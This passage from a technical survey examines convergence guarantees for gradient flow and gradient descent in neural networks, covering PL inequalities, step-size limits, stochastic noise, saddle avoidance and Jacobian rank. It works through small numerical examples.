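Researchers have studied nonlinear networks with one hidden layer in the limit of infinitely many units, where the output is the average of the units' contributions rather than their sum. This scaling avoids lazy training. In the limit, the output is linear in the probability distribution of the units' parameters, so the squared loss is convex in that distribution.

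Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that if the starting distribution of the weights covers the parameter space densely enough and gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimiser. Their theorem covers ReLU networks and single-output networks with bounded activation functions. Petit and colleagues corrected part of the proof for bounded activations by adding an assumption, and extended the approach to activations such as GELU and to a single attention layer.

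Suppose, for contradiction, that the distribution of units converges to a limit that is not a global minimiser. Let w be a unit's output weight, θ its other parameters, and g(θ) the rate at which the loss changes when one adds a little output from a unit with those parameters. Under gradient flow, w changes at the rate −g(θ). Convexity then implies that g is nonzero somewhere at the limit. Under further conditions there is an *escape region*, for example one where w is positive and g(θ) is negative, which units cannot leave once training is close to the limit. Inside it, w² keeps growing at or above a fixed rate. A starting distribution with full support always leaves a positive share of units in this region, so the average of w² tends to infinity, which contradicts convergence.

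This argument does not bound σ. It rules out bad limits at finite parameters, but the distribution might not converge, as when the parameters of f(u, v) went to infinity. The conditions for an escape region are also hard to check. For GELU-type activations, one construction needs inputs drawn from a probability density, which excludes a finite training set. Another allows finite data but requires the size of g to have a non-degenerate local maximum.

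Petit and colleagues show that if the infinite-width flow converges, then for every ε > 0 there is a width beyond which the finite network's loss ends within ε of the lowest possible value. They give no formula for this width and no rate of convergence.

Depth makes such results harder to prove, even for residual networks. Barboni, Peyré and Vialard study residual networks in the limit of infinite depth and prove a local PL inequality. Gradient flow then converges to a global minimiser if the network has enough features and the initial loss is small enough. The small initial loss keeps the flow in the region where the inequality holds, as the bound on L(θ₀) does in Chatterjee's criterion.

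Zhang and Peyré need an extra assumption even for linear residual networks. Each layer has its own conserved quantities, but a product of well-conditioned layers can still be nearly singular. To rule this out, they assume that the matrix each layer adds to the identity, before division by the depth, has norm at most B throughout training, which the conservation laws do not guarantee. For very deep networks, this bound multiplies the guaranteed rate by about e^(−2B), which is 0.14 for B = 1 and 0.0025 for B = 3.

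### What the theorems guarantee from a random start

The table compares the main results by where training may start. "Global minimum" means the lowest loss the network can reach, which is zero only if the network can fit the targets.

| Result | Network and data | Start | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Mondelli | one layer of width n, then narrowing layers | special | zero loss, exponential rate |
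| Nguyen and Mondelli | same, with one layer of width about n² | standard random | zero loss, exponential rate, high probability |
| Chatterjee | any fixed width, linearly independent inputs | special, with positive weights | zero loss, exponential rate |
| Chatterjee | same | standard random | zero loss with positive, often tiny probability |
| Nguegnang and colleagues | two linear layers | almost every start in a bounded set | global minimum, no rate |
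| Zhang and Peyré | two linear layers | any with g > 0 | global minimum, exponential rate |
| Petit and colleagues | one hidden layer, infinite width | full support | global minimum if the flow converges |

For nonlinear networks of finite width, the only guarantee in the table that holds with high probability from a standard random start needs a layer of about n² units and keeps the weights near their initial values. Petit and colleagues conclude that there is still no general theory for finite nonlinear networks that works without relying on lazy scaling, a start near a good solution or special structure. They also cite a proof that gradient descent from a standard random start can take time exponential in the depth, even for a linear network with one unit per layer, so a guarantee of eventual convergence can be of little practical use.

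## Gradient descent with small steps

If J has full rank, gradient flow decreases the loss whenever it is positive, but a finite step of gradient descent can overshoot and increase the loss. A convergence proof in discrete time therefore needs an upper bound on the step size η as well as a lower bound on σ.

### The residual after one step

A step moves the parameters by −ηJᵀr. If J stayed constant along the step, the outputs would change by exactly −ηJJᵀr. In general J changes a little on the way, so

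r ← (I − ηJJᵀ)r + e,

where the vector e accounts for that change. Suppose, as in the wide-network proofs, that J changes at a rate of at most β per unit of distance. After a fraction s of the step, J differs from its initial value by at most sβη‖Jᵀr‖. Averaging over s and multiplying by the length of the step gives

‖e‖ ≤ ½βη²‖Jᵀr‖².

For the output ab with target 1, β = 1 and the formula is exact:

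r ← (1 − η(a² + b²))r + η²r²ab.

A step with η = 0.1 from (2, 1), where r = 1, gives a main term of 0.5 and an error of 0.02, within the bound of 0.025. Halving η reduces the error to 0.005.

For small η, the main term lowers the loss by about η‖Jᵀr‖², and e can raise it by at most about ½βη²‖r‖‖Jᵀr‖². Both amounts are proportional to ‖Jᵀr‖², so e can cancel only a small fraction of the decrease if η is well below 2/(β‖r‖), however small σ is.

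The main term sets another limit on the step size η. At each step it multiplies the part of the residual along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so that part shrinks only if ηλ < 2. This limit depends on the kernel's largest eigenvalue, which a full-rank Jacobian does not bound, since full rank only guarantees that the smallest eigenvalue is positive.

The earlier linear model with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2) has kernel eigenvalues 1 and 4. Its J is constant and has full rank everywhere, and e is zero. With both targets equal to 1 and a start at zero, the loss after k steps is ½[(1 − η)^(2k) + (1 − 4η)^(2k)]:

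| Steps | η = 0.1 | η = 0.4 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.36 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.393 | 0.130 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 0.177 | 0.0060 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 0.061 | 0.000037 | 418 |
| 20 | 0.0074 | 0.0000000013 | 350,000 |

With η = 0.4, each step multiplies the two residuals by 0.6 and −0.6, and no other constant step gives a better worst-case rate here. At η = 0.5, the second residual alternates between −1 and 1 forever, and above 0.5 it diverges. With η = 0.6, for example, the multipliers are 0.4 and −1.4, so the first residual shrinks quickly while the second grows.

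### A linear rate from the PL inequality

The standard proof of convergence replaces the kernel's largest eigenvalue with a smoothness constant M, for which

‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ M‖θ − θ′‖.

Assume first that this holds everywhere. Partway through a step, the gradient then differs from its starting value by at most M times the distance covered, and integrating along the step gives

L(θ − η∇L) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ½ηM)‖∇L‖².

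The loss therefore falls at every step if η < 2/M and the gradient is not zero. If L also satisfies the PL inequality ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL, then

L(θ − η∇L) ≤ [1 − 2μη(1 − ½ηM)] L(θ).

With η = 1/M, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − μ/M, so the number of steps needed to reduce it by a fixed factor is proportional to M/μ. Karimi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper arguing that the PL inequality is also necessary for gradient descent to converge linearly.

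In the linear model, μ = 1 and M = 4. For η = 0.4, the proof guarantees that each step multiplies the loss by at most 0.84, but in the table the factor is 0.36. The bound is loose because it combines the slow progress in the flattest direction with the overshoot in the steepest. Kassing and Kruse (2026), in *Optimal Asymptotic Rates for (Stochastic) Gradient Descent under the Local PL-Condition*, recover the sharper factor, the larger of (1 − ημ)² and (1 − ηM)², for gradient descent near a minimum where the PL inequality holds locally, even if the loss is not convex there. Their proof relies on the minima forming a smooth surface. Moving along this surface hardly changes the loss, and in the perpendicular directions the loss is nearly quadratic.

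### A ball the iterates cannot leave

For a neural network, the bound σ ≥ σ\* and the smoothness constant M are valid at best on a region of parameter space. If both are valid on a ball around the start θ₀ with radius greater than 2‖r(0)‖/σ\*, then gradient descent with any step size η up to 1/M never leaves the ball.

To prove this, consider a step of size s ≤ 1/M that stays inside. It lowers the loss by at least ½s‖∇L‖². Writing the loss as ½‖r‖² and using ‖∇L‖ ≥ σ\*‖r‖, we get

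s‖∇L‖ ≤ (2/σ\*) · (decrease in ‖r‖).

The left side is the length of the step, so the lengths of all the steps so far add up to at most 2/σ\* times the total decrease in ‖r‖. That decrease is at most ‖r(0)‖, so the parameters have travelled at most 2‖r(0)‖/σ\*.

The inequality assumes that the next step stays inside the ball, which we still need to prove. If the step left the ball, we could shorten it to end exactly on the boundary. The shortened step lies inside the ball, so the inequality applies to it and the total distance travelled is still at most 2‖r(0)‖/σ\*. This is less than the radius, so the endpoint cannot be on the boundary, and the full step must stay inside the ball.

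Every iterate therefore stays inside, and after k steps

L(θₖ) ≤ (1 − ησ\*²)^k L(θ₀).

As with the flow, the parameters converge to an interpolating solution, but the required radius is twice as large. For general η, the radius is ‖r(0)‖/(σ\*(1 − ½ηM)), which approaches the flow's ‖r(0)‖/σ\* as η tends to zero.

For the output ab with target 1, the ball condition was a² + b² ≥ 4|ab − 1| for the flow, and it becomes a² + b² ≥ 8|ab − 1| for gradient descent. The start (3, 0) satisfies the new condition, with a ball of radius 1.5 in which σ is at least 1.5. The sharpness is below 26.3 throughout this ball, so the proof allows steps of 0.038. At the solution the flow reaches, the sharpness is only about 9.2, so gradient descent near that point would also converge with steps of up to 0.21. The discrete-time theorems for wide networks use the same approach, with step sizes such as Du and colleagues'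 λ₀/n².

### Why deep networks have no global smoothness constant

Even when the output is just ab, the loss has no smoothness constant that holds over the whole parameter space. At the exact fit (c, 1/c), the sharpness is c² + 1/c², which grows without limit as c does. So for any fixed step size η, some exact fits are so sharp that gradient descent moves away from them.

Some optimisation theorists replace M with a bound that depends on the size of the gradient or on the loss. These bounds fail in the same example, because the gradient and the loss are both zero at every point (c, 1/c). A valid bound has to depend on the parameters themselves.

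Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, derive such a bound for fully connected networks with one output and H ≥ 2 layers of weights. They place no condition on the width, the data or the starting point. The activation function must have a bounded slope that changes smoothly, which covers tanh, softplus and GELU but excludes ReLU. They prove that

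‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ C(1 + √L(θ)) · P · ‖θ − θ′‖,

where P is the sum of ‖θ‖ʲ‖θ′‖ᵏ over all non-negative whole numbers j and k with j + k ≤ 2H − 2. A network with one linear unit per layer shows where the degree comes from. Its output is a product of H weights times the input, so each entry of J contains H − 1 weights and each entry of the kernel contains 2H − 2.

Their step size shrinks as the parameters grow:

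η = 1/[ρ(1 + √L(θ))(1 + ‖θ‖ + … + ‖θ‖^(2H−2))].

With this rule, each step lowers the loss by at least η‖∇L‖²/(2H), even if the parameters go to infinity. The smallest squared gradient norm over the first T steps is of order 1/T^(1/H).

To see why depth appears in the exponent, let τ be the sum of the first T step sizes, the discrete counterpart of training time. After these steps the parameters have moved at most order √τ, as under gradient flow. The step-size rule therefore allows steps of order at least 1/τ^(H−1), so τ grows at least like T^(1/H). Since the sum of η‖∇L‖² over all steps is at most 2H times the initial loss, the smallest ‖∇L‖² is at most of order 1/τ, and hence at most of order T^(−1/H).

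For four layers, making the guarantee ten times as strong takes 10,000 times as many steps. If the parameters stay bounded, a constant step size gives the better rate 1/T. For a four-layer tanh network with squared loss, inputs between −1 and 1 and a largest layer of 3,072 units, the constant ρ is about 1.3 × 10¹⁰, so the permitted step size is below 10⁻¹⁰.

Mu and Klabjan's theorem gives small gradients but not zero loss. Since ‖∇L‖ ≥ σ‖r‖, a small gradient implies a small residual only if σ is not also small. But suppose that σ ≥ σ\* > 0 at every iterate. Then the argument used for the ball bounds the total distance the parameters travel by a multiple of H‖r(0)‖/σ\*. The parameters stay bounded, so the step size stays above a positive constant and the loss converges to zero at a linear rate. For these networks, a uniform positive lower bound on σ along the path is therefore enough in discrete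 time too, provided that the step size adapts to the parameters.

Mu and Klabjan tested the step-size rule, with ρ replaced by a tuned constant, on CIFAR-10 using GELU networks whose hidden layers had 512 units. With four layers, the adaptive steps gave faster and more stable training than constant steps of comparable size. To study depth separately, they built networks whose layers share nearly all their weights, so that extra layers add no parameters. Deeper versions trained more slowly, except that the two-layer network improved quickly at first and then its loss levelled off above that of the others. When they extended its training from 100 to 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), its parameters kept growing while the loss hardly changed, which suggests a stationary point at infinity.

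These runs used random batches and ten-class cross-entropy, neither of which the theorem covers. They support shrinking the step as the weights grow, but they do not test the exponent 1/H. Mu and Klabjan leave open whether that exponent is a real limitation or an artifact of the proof.

### Following the flow

Another way to prove convergence in discrete time is to show that gradient descent stays close to a gradient flow that converges. One step of size η differs from the flow over time η by an error of order η². Later steps amplify or shrink this error, because each step multiplies a small gap between two points by approximately I − η∇²L, where ∇²L is the Hessian of the loss.

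If the loss is convex, this matrix does not enlarge the gap as long as η is at most 2/M, so the errors only add up. For a convex classification loss whose gradient has length at most 1, *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) bounds the gap between gradient descent and the flow after time T by ½MηT.

In a direction where the loss curves downwards with second derivative −m, each step multiplies the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow by 1 + ηm. Over a time t, an existing gap grows by a factor of nearly e^(mt), and the total gap can reach the order of η(e^(mt) − 1)/m. For the output ab with target 1, the saddle at the origin has m = 1. If a = b = 10⁻⁶ at the start, gradient flow enlarges both parameters by a factor of about 22,000 by time 10, while gradient descent with η = 0.1 enlarges them by about 13,800. This gap is harmless because gradient descent leaves the saddle along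 the same line, only later.

The gap between gradient descent and gradient flow can be more than a difference in timing. Elkabetz and Cohen construct a loss on which the flow first crosses a region where two directions have different negative curvatures, and then one where their curvatures are equal. Gradient descent drifts slightly off the flow's path in the first region, and the drift grows exponentially in the second. Unless the step size η is exponentially small in t, no iterate of gradient descent comes close to the flow's position at time t.

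In their general theorem, the permitted step size depends on the integral of m(t) along the flow, where −m(t) is a lower bound on the Hessian's eigenvalues near the flow at time t. The worst case therefore requires strong negative curvature that persists. For deep networks with linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU units, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue can be arbitrarily negative somewhere in parameter space if there are at least three layers. But a flow that starts near zero keeps the layers balanced and avoids such places. For linear networks, the negative curvature along its path is at most about

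(H − 1) · √d · ‖G‖ · ‖W‖^(1−2/H),

where W is the product of the weight matrices, G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and d is the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller. It is small at the start because W is small, and it vanishes again near a best fit because G does. For ReLU networks, Elkabetz and Cohen prove a similar bound only in regions where no unit switches on or off, and their theorem on the gap does not extend across the kinks.

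They turn this into a convergence theorem for deep linear networks with one output, squared loss and whitened inputs, scaled so that the best linear fit has length 1. The start must be balanced, with a product W of length at most 0.2 that is neither zero nor pointing exactly away from the best fit. A random balanced start satisfies this with probability one if there are at least two input coordinates. Gradient descent then gets within any chosen ε of the lowest possible loss, and they give a formula for the number of steps.

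The formula allows only extremely small steps. For three layers, a W of length 0.2 at right angles to the best fit, and ε = 0.01, it permits η of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ and requires about 2 × 10²⁶ steps. The number of steps also grows exponentially with depth, as it can for the linear networks with one unit per layer mentioned earlier.

Elkabetz and Cohen's experiments suggest that gradient descent follows gradient flow at much larger step sizes. They trained three-layer networks with 50 units in each hidden layer on the MNIST digits, using cross-entropy and the full training set at every step. Runs with η = 0.001 had similar training loss to runs with steps 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller, and the gaps between their parameters were small compared with the distance the parameters had moved from the start. The same held for linear and ReLU units and for convolutional networks. The evidence is indirect,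 since nobody can run the flow itself, and it covers only 10,000 steps of a fairly small size. They also speculate that weight decay sometimes helps to lower the training loss because it adds a positive constant to every Hessian eigenvalue and so keeps gradient descent closer to the flow.

### When gradient descent inherits the flow's convergence

After their theorem on the rank of J, Chen and Moore remark that "numerical gradient descent does not significantly diverge from this behavior". The remark is false without a limit on the step size, and they do not state one.

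The paper's networks apply a fixed function g to h = Wx + b. This class includes linear models, since g may return just the first coordinate of h. For such a model with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), the kernel, including the bias, has eigenvalues of about 1.7 and 5.3, and gradient descent diverges from almost every start if the step size η is above 0.38. Larger inputs lower this limit, so no single step size works for all datasets.

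Even for one fixed dataset, there may be no step size that works from every start. Suppose that the output is θ + θ³ and the target is 0. The Jacobian 1 + 3θ² is never below 1, so the flow converges exponentially from everywhere. Gradient descent multiplies θ by

1 − η(1 + θ²)(1 + 3θ²),

so it diverges from any start large enough to make this factor less than −1. For η = 0.1, that means every θ beyond about 1.39 in size. A smaller η moves the threshold outwards but never removes it.

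A weaker claim is true for smooth networks, and its proof combines both routes. Suppose the flow from a given start converges to an interpolating solution where J has full rank. By continuity, σ has a positive lower bound on some ball around that solution. After enough time, the flow is well inside this ball and its residual is very small. If η is small enough, gradient descent is close to the flow at that time, so the ball argument applies from there on and the loss converges to zero. Each such start therefore has its own threshold below which every step size works, though this threshold may be extremely small.

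This argument needs the flow to converge, which full rank does not guarantee. When the flow does not converge, small steps do not help. For the earlier function f(u, v) = v⁴ − 2v² − e^(−u) with target 1, starting from (0, ½), both the flow and gradient descent with any η below 1/12 stay in the strip |v| < 1, where the loss never drops below ½.

### Random batches and vanishing noise

In the simplest version of stochastic gradient descent, each step draws one example at random and uses n times its gradient as an estimate of ∇L. The estimate is correct on average, and its difference from ∇L is called the *gradient noise*.

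This noise disappears at an interpolating solution. The gradient of example i's loss is Jᵢᵀrᵢ, where Jᵢ contains the example's rows of J and rᵢ is its part of the residual. At an interpolating solution every rᵢ is zero, so every gradient estimate is also zero. Away from the solution, the average squared noise is at most 2nG²L, where G is an upper bound on the singular values of every Jᵢ, so the noise shrinks with the loss.

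When no parameters fit every example exactly, stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size has what *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) calls a noise floor. Suppose two examples have the same output θ but targets 0 and 1. The best θ is ½, but each step moves θ towards the target of one randomly drawn example. With η = 0.1, θ keeps fluctuating around ½ with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If both targets are 1, every step multiplies the distance to 1 by 0.8, whichever example is drawn.

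The noise from sampling examples still lowers the largest step size at which training converges. In the linear model with kernel eigenvalues 1 and 4, gradient descent on one random example at a time multiplies the second residual by 1 − 8η whenever it draws the second example. It therefore diverges when η > ¼, which is half the limit for gradient descent on the full training set.

Kassing and Kruse prove a general result that gives the same limit. They assume that near a minimum the average squared noise is at most s times the loss, and that the PL inequality and the smoothness constant M hold there. Any step size below

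2/(M + s/2)

then gives linear convergence with high probability, once the iterates come close enough to the minimum. In the linear model s = 8, so the limit is 2/(4 + 4) = ¼. An earlier theorem, which assumes the PL inequality everywhere, permits only steps below 0.1 in this example and guarantees a factor of 0.95 per step at best. Kassing and Kruse's best guaranteed factor is 0.80. However, theirs is an asymptotic rate, whereas the earlier bound holds from the first step.

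Averages over many runs do not determine how a single run behaves. Galli, Parletta and Paudice (2026), in *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime*, prove a bound for single runs under a global PL inequality. They require that every minimiser of the full loss also minimises each example's loss, which holds automatically when an exact fit exists. Here L is the average of the examples' losses, each with smoothness constant M. With step size μ/(5M²), the loss after k steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

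(1/√δ) · (1 − μ²/(5M²))^(k/2) · L(θ₀).

If μ/M = 0.01, this bound halves after about 69,000 steps, compared with 69 for the earlier bound on full gradient descent. Each step on a single example takes much less computation, but for a small dataset the saving does not make up for needing 1,000 times as many steps.

Galli and colleagues also show that the dependence on δ cannot be much milder in general, even for strongly convex losses. They construct a problem with a small chance that every example drawn so far has a zero gradient, in which case the parameters have not moved, whatever the step size. Similarly, in the linear model, there is a 1/1,024 chance that the second example is not drawn in the first ten steps, which leaves its residual unchanged.

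A global PL inequality is unrealistic for neural networks, and it conflicts with a common assumption about the noise. Karimi and colleagues note that their 2016 analysis of stochastic gradient descent assumed bounded gradients, whereas under the PL inequality gradients grow without limit wherever the loss does. If the inequality holds only on a ball, an unlucky sequence of draws can carry the parameters outside it. Kassing and Kruse allow for this with a probability of failure that they can make as small as they like by starting closer to the minimum. They leave open whether training from a random start ever gets that close.

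## Whether finite steps avoid the rank-deficient parameters

Gradient flow follows a continuous path, while gradient descent visits only isolated points. Chen and Moore expect this difference to help gradient descent. They say the flow changes direction unpredictably where J loses rank, but practical gradient descent "will almost surely 'miss' or 'tunnel through'" such places. The two may therefore follow different paths after a crossing.

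### Missing the set or jumping across it

A set of parameters has *measure zero* if boxes of arbitrarily small total volume can cover it. A random initialisation with a probability density, such as Gaussian weights, lands in such a set with probability zero. The *codimension* of a surface is the dimension of the surrounding space minus the dimension of the surface. In three-dimensional space, a plane has codimension 1, a line has codimension 2, and both have measure zero.

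In the earlier case of one hidden layer, one output and linearly independent inputs, J can lose rank only where all m output weights are zero, and the set of such parameters has codimension m. Chen and Moore consider the flow very unlikely to meet this set when m is large. The rank-deficient set is smaller still, because J also contains the n × m matrix of hidden outputs. When the output weights are zero, J loses rank only if that matrix has rank below n. For a strictly increasing smooth activation function and m ≥ n, this condition adds m − n + 1 to the codimension. With 1,000 examples and 3,072 hidden units, the codimension is 5,145.

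If the set of rank-deficient parameters has codimension at least 2, a smooth flow from almost every start misses it at all finite times. A surface of codimension 1 can lie across the flow's path, as the plane c = 0 does in the three-parameter network with outputs ca and cb. When both targets equal 1, the flow from (a, b, c) = (1, 1, −½) crosses this plane and ends at an exact fit near (1.13, 1.13, 0.89). Gradient descent with η = 0.1 steps over the plane on its second update, moving from c = −0.20 to c = 0.02, and ends 0.06 from the flow's limit.

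Crossing the plane does no harm because the flow's velocity, −Jᵀr, varies smoothly there. The usual bound on the gap between gradient descent and the flow depends on the Hessian, not on the rank of J. Chen and Moore's description fits the rescaled flow better, since that flow's velocity, −J⁺r, can grow without limit as J loses rank.

Gradient descent and the ordinary flow can have different limits when the flow converges to a rank-deficient point. An example is the output θ³ with target −1, starting from θ = 1. The Jacobian J = 3θ² loses rank only at θ = 0. The flow approaches 0 but never passes it, so the loss tends to ½. Gradient descent with η = 0.2 jumps from 1 to −0.2 in its first step, and after ten steps it is at −0.996, close to the exact fit at −1.

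With η = 0.1, however, the first step ends at 0.4 and the later iterates approach 0 but never equal it, so gradient descent converges to the rank-deficient set without ever entering it. The same happens from every starting point between 0 and 1.2.

Gradient descent can converge to rank-deficient parameters even when the set of such parameters has high codimension. For example, if the output is θ₁³ + … + θₚ³ and the target is −1, J loses rank only at the origin, which has codimension p. Gradient descent with small enough steps still converges to the origin from any start with all parameters positive.

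### Why almost every start avoids the set at every step

The claim that gradient descent misses the set has a rigorous version for networks whose activation functions are analytic, such as tanh and GELU. An analytic function equals a convergent power series around every point. For these networks, the determinant of JJᵀ is an analytic function of θ that is zero exactly where J loses rank. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, by a theorem that Wang takes from Mityagin. So if J has full rank at a single θ, it has full rank at almost every θ.

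This covers only the starting point. Each later step applies the map G(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ), so the k-th iterate is rank-deficient only if the start belongs to the set of points that k applications of G carry into the rank-deficient set. This set of starts has measure zero as long as G never maps a set of positive measure into one of measure zero. Since there are countably many steps, and a countable union of measure-zero sets has measure zero, almost every start then avoids the rank-deficient set at every step.

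An unlucky step size can break the condition on G. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025) illustrate this in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* with a one-parameter loss that equals ½θ⁴ − 3θ² + 8 between −2 and 2, and θ² elsewhere. With η = ½, a single step moves every starting point outside that interval to θ = 0, a local maximum with loss 8, where gradient descent stays. With η = ¼, a step from the same points only halves θ.

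For an analytic loss, such step sizes are rare. The condition on G holds if the derivative of G, I − η∇²L, is invertible at almost every θ. At any fixed θ, the determinant of this matrix is a polynomial in η of degree at most p, so it vanishes for at most p values of η. For every other η, the determinant is an analytic function of θ that is not identically zero, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. In the linear model with kernel eigenvalues 1 and 4, the excluded step sizes are 1 and ¼.

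Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, prove that the condition holds for almost every step size whenever the loss is twice continuously differentiable. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove it for fully connected, convolutional and attention layers with piecewise analytic activation functions, which include ReLU, and their result also covers random batches. They use the layered structure of networks to rule out the case where an inner function maps every point into the set where the outer function is not analytic. In that case, a composition of functions that are analytic almost everywhere might not be analytic anywhere.

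### Saddles that repel gradient descent

The preceding argument covers individual iterates but not their limits. In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) prove that gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle, if the gradient is Lipschitz with constant M and the step size η is below 1/M.

Near a strict saddle, each step enlarges any displacement in a direction of negative curvature. The points whose iterates never leave the saddle's neighbourhood lie on a surface of lower dimension than the parameter space, so they have measure zero. Lee and colleagues extend this to distant starting points by showing that G is one-to-one with a smooth inverse. Two distinct points with the same image would satisfy θ − θ′ = η(∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)), but the right-hand side is shorter than the left when ηM < 1. Because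 the inverse of G is smooth, it maps sets of measure zero to sets of measure zero.

Their example is the loss ½a² + ¼b⁴ − ½b², which has a strict saddle at the origin. Gradient descent with a small step size η converges to the saddle from nearby starts only if b = 0. With η = 0.1, it also converges there from the distant lines b = ±√11, because one step takes those starts exactly to b = 0. These two additional lines still have measure zero.

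The theorem covers at most countably many saddles. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2016) removed this restriction. This matters for overparameterised networks because their stationary points typically form continuous families. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the result to methods such as coordinate descent and mirror descent. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (Schaeffer and McCalla, 2019) allows steps up to 2/M under a condition on the points where G's derivative is singular. Musat and Boumal's result requires no smoothness constant and covers almost every constant step size, as well as a rule that chooses each step by trial.

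If every stationary point with positive loss is a strict saddle, gradient descent on a smooth network can therefore converge only to an exact fit from almost every starting point. The three-parameter network satisfies this condition whenever at least one target is nonzero. For example, with targets 1 and −1, the Hessian at the positive-loss stationary point (t, t, 0) has the negative eigenvalue t² − √(t⁴ + 2).

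At t = 0 this eigenvalue is about −1.4, but at t = 10 it is −0.01, while the sharpness is 200. Gradient descent with η = 0.005 then needs about 14,000 steps to double a small displacement in the unstable direction. Musat and Boumal cite a proof that gradient descent can need exponentially many steps to get past saddles, even from sets of starting points with positive measure. Adding random noise in all directions reduces the number of steps to polynomial.

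The strict-saddle theorem does not cover a model with output θ³ and target −1, because the second derivative of the loss is zero at θ = 0. Musat and Boumal use the loss θ³ to show that their theorem cannot extend to such points. Deep networks also have such points, as in the earlier example of the product abc.

### Wang's theorem for transformers and other architectures

Wang combines the measure-zero argument with a convergence proof for a broad class of networks, including transformers, the architecture of large language models. The network is a chain of blocks. Each block except the last adds a correction to its input, u ← u + φ(u), and the last block produces the output. The theorem assumes that:

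- The inputs have a joint probability density, though they need not be independent. The targets can be anything.
- Every block is analytic. Tanh, GELU, softmax attention and the usual forms of normalisation qualify, but ReLU does not.
- The outputs and derivatives of each block, and the rates at which they change, grow at most polynomially with the weights and the block's input.
- Some block before the last has more than nq parameters. For almost all weights, there are inputs to this block for which the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the block's parameters have rank nq.

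Only the last assumption restricts the width. Wang verifies it for a GELU block with more than nq hidden units, followed by a linear output layer. He expands GELU in a power series to show that a determinant is nonzero for one choice of weights and inputs. Because the determinant is analytic, it is then nonzero for almost all weights. A transformer qualifies if it normalises the input to each attention and feedforward block and its last feedforward block has more than nq hidden units, though its other layers can be narrow.

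For CIFAR-10, nq is 500,000. In Wang's theorem, inputs and outputs have the same number of coordinates, so applying it directly to the images would raise the width to 154 million. Mu and Klabjan call this requirement highly unrealistic. Wang notes that the bound may not be sharp, and the proof for the GELU block uses only n of its hidden units. That would reduce the width to 50,000, about the same as in the 1990s arguments.

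The proof also has to keep the parameters bounded, so that a smoothness constant M exists. Wang fixes a stationary point θ\* and a tolerance ε, and assumes that wherever ‖∇L‖ > ε in a ball of radius R around θ\*,

∇L(θ)·(θ − θ\*) ≥ −ρ‖∇L(θ)‖².

This limits how far gradient descent can drift from θ\*. Every continuously differentiable loss satisfies the inequality with ρ = R/ε, so the assumption is mild. But the radius that the theorem requires grows with ρ, and with this default value, R grows like 1/ε for small ε. Since M can grow like a power of R, a smaller tolerance can require much smaller steps.

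The step size η must be at most 1 and below 2/M by a fixed margin, and it must avoid finitely many values for the reason given above. Wang also allows an arbitrarily small rescaling of the blocks before training, so that the early layers do not collapse the data. Under further assumptions about initialisation, the permitted step size depends on the depth and on the smaller dimension of each weight matrix, but not on the largest width.

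For almost every start, and with probability one over the inputs, gradient descent then reaches a point where ‖∇L‖ ≤ ε. Until it does, the loss satisfies

L(θₖ) ≤ L(θ₀) · ∏ₛ [1 − 2ησₛ²(1 − ½ηM)],

where the product runs over the steps s = 0, …, k − 1, and σₛ is the smallest singular value of J at step s. This is the usual argument from the PL inequality, with a different constant at each step. The measure-zero argument guarantees that every σₛ is positive.

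The product tends to zero only if the sum of the σₛ² is infinite, which is the discrete counterpart of the integral condition for the flow. The sum can be finite even when every σₛ² is positive. For example, with output θ³, target −1 and η = 0.1, θ shrinks roughly like 1/(0.3k) over k steps, so σ² shrinks like 1/k⁴ and the sum is finite.

Wang does not claim convergence to zero loss, and states that gradient descent may approach bad stationary points from outside the rank-deficient set. Wang describes the conclusion as convergence to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, but the theorem gives a small gradient, which does not imply that a stationary point is nearby. In the earlier example f(u, v), the gradient tends to zero from the starting point (0, ½), although every stationary point is more than a distance of 1 away. Mu and Klabjan's theorem also gives small gradients, at any width,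 so Wang's distinctive contribution is full rank at every step for a wide range of architectures.

### Full rank with an exponentially small σ

The Jacobian can have full rank at every step even when σ is tiny, as in the linear networks with one unit per layer mentioned earlier. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) studies these networks, whose output is w₁w₂⋯w_H for H layers. Their Jacobian loses rank only where at least two weights are zero, which is a set of codimension 2. Therefore, for all but finitely many step sizes, the Jacobian keeps full rank at every step from almost every starting point.

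Each entry of J is a product of H − 1 weights. Standard random initialisation gives the weights mean zero and variance one. If they are Gaussian, their average absolute value is about 0.8, so the average size of an entry is about 0.8^(H−1), or less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 100 layers.

Shamir proves that for a target such as −1, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in H to bring the loss within a fixed distance of its minimum. This holds with probability tending to one exponentially fast as H grows, even for step sizes that are exponentially large in H. The main difficulty is showing that the gradient is tiny throughout a region around the starting point, not only at that point.

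Starting all weights near 1 does not help if the target is negative. In Shamir's example with seven weights and target −1, all the weights first shrink, and their product soon becomes very small. Progress then almost stops until one weight becomes negative, after which the others grow and the loss falls to zero. The length of the slow phase grows exponentially with H.

Shamir also proves a nearly matching upper bound for the squared loss. Under mild conditions on the starting point and with small enough steps, gradient descent reaches any loss ε > 0 in at most exp(Õ(H)) · log(1/ε) steps, where Õ hides logarithmic factors.

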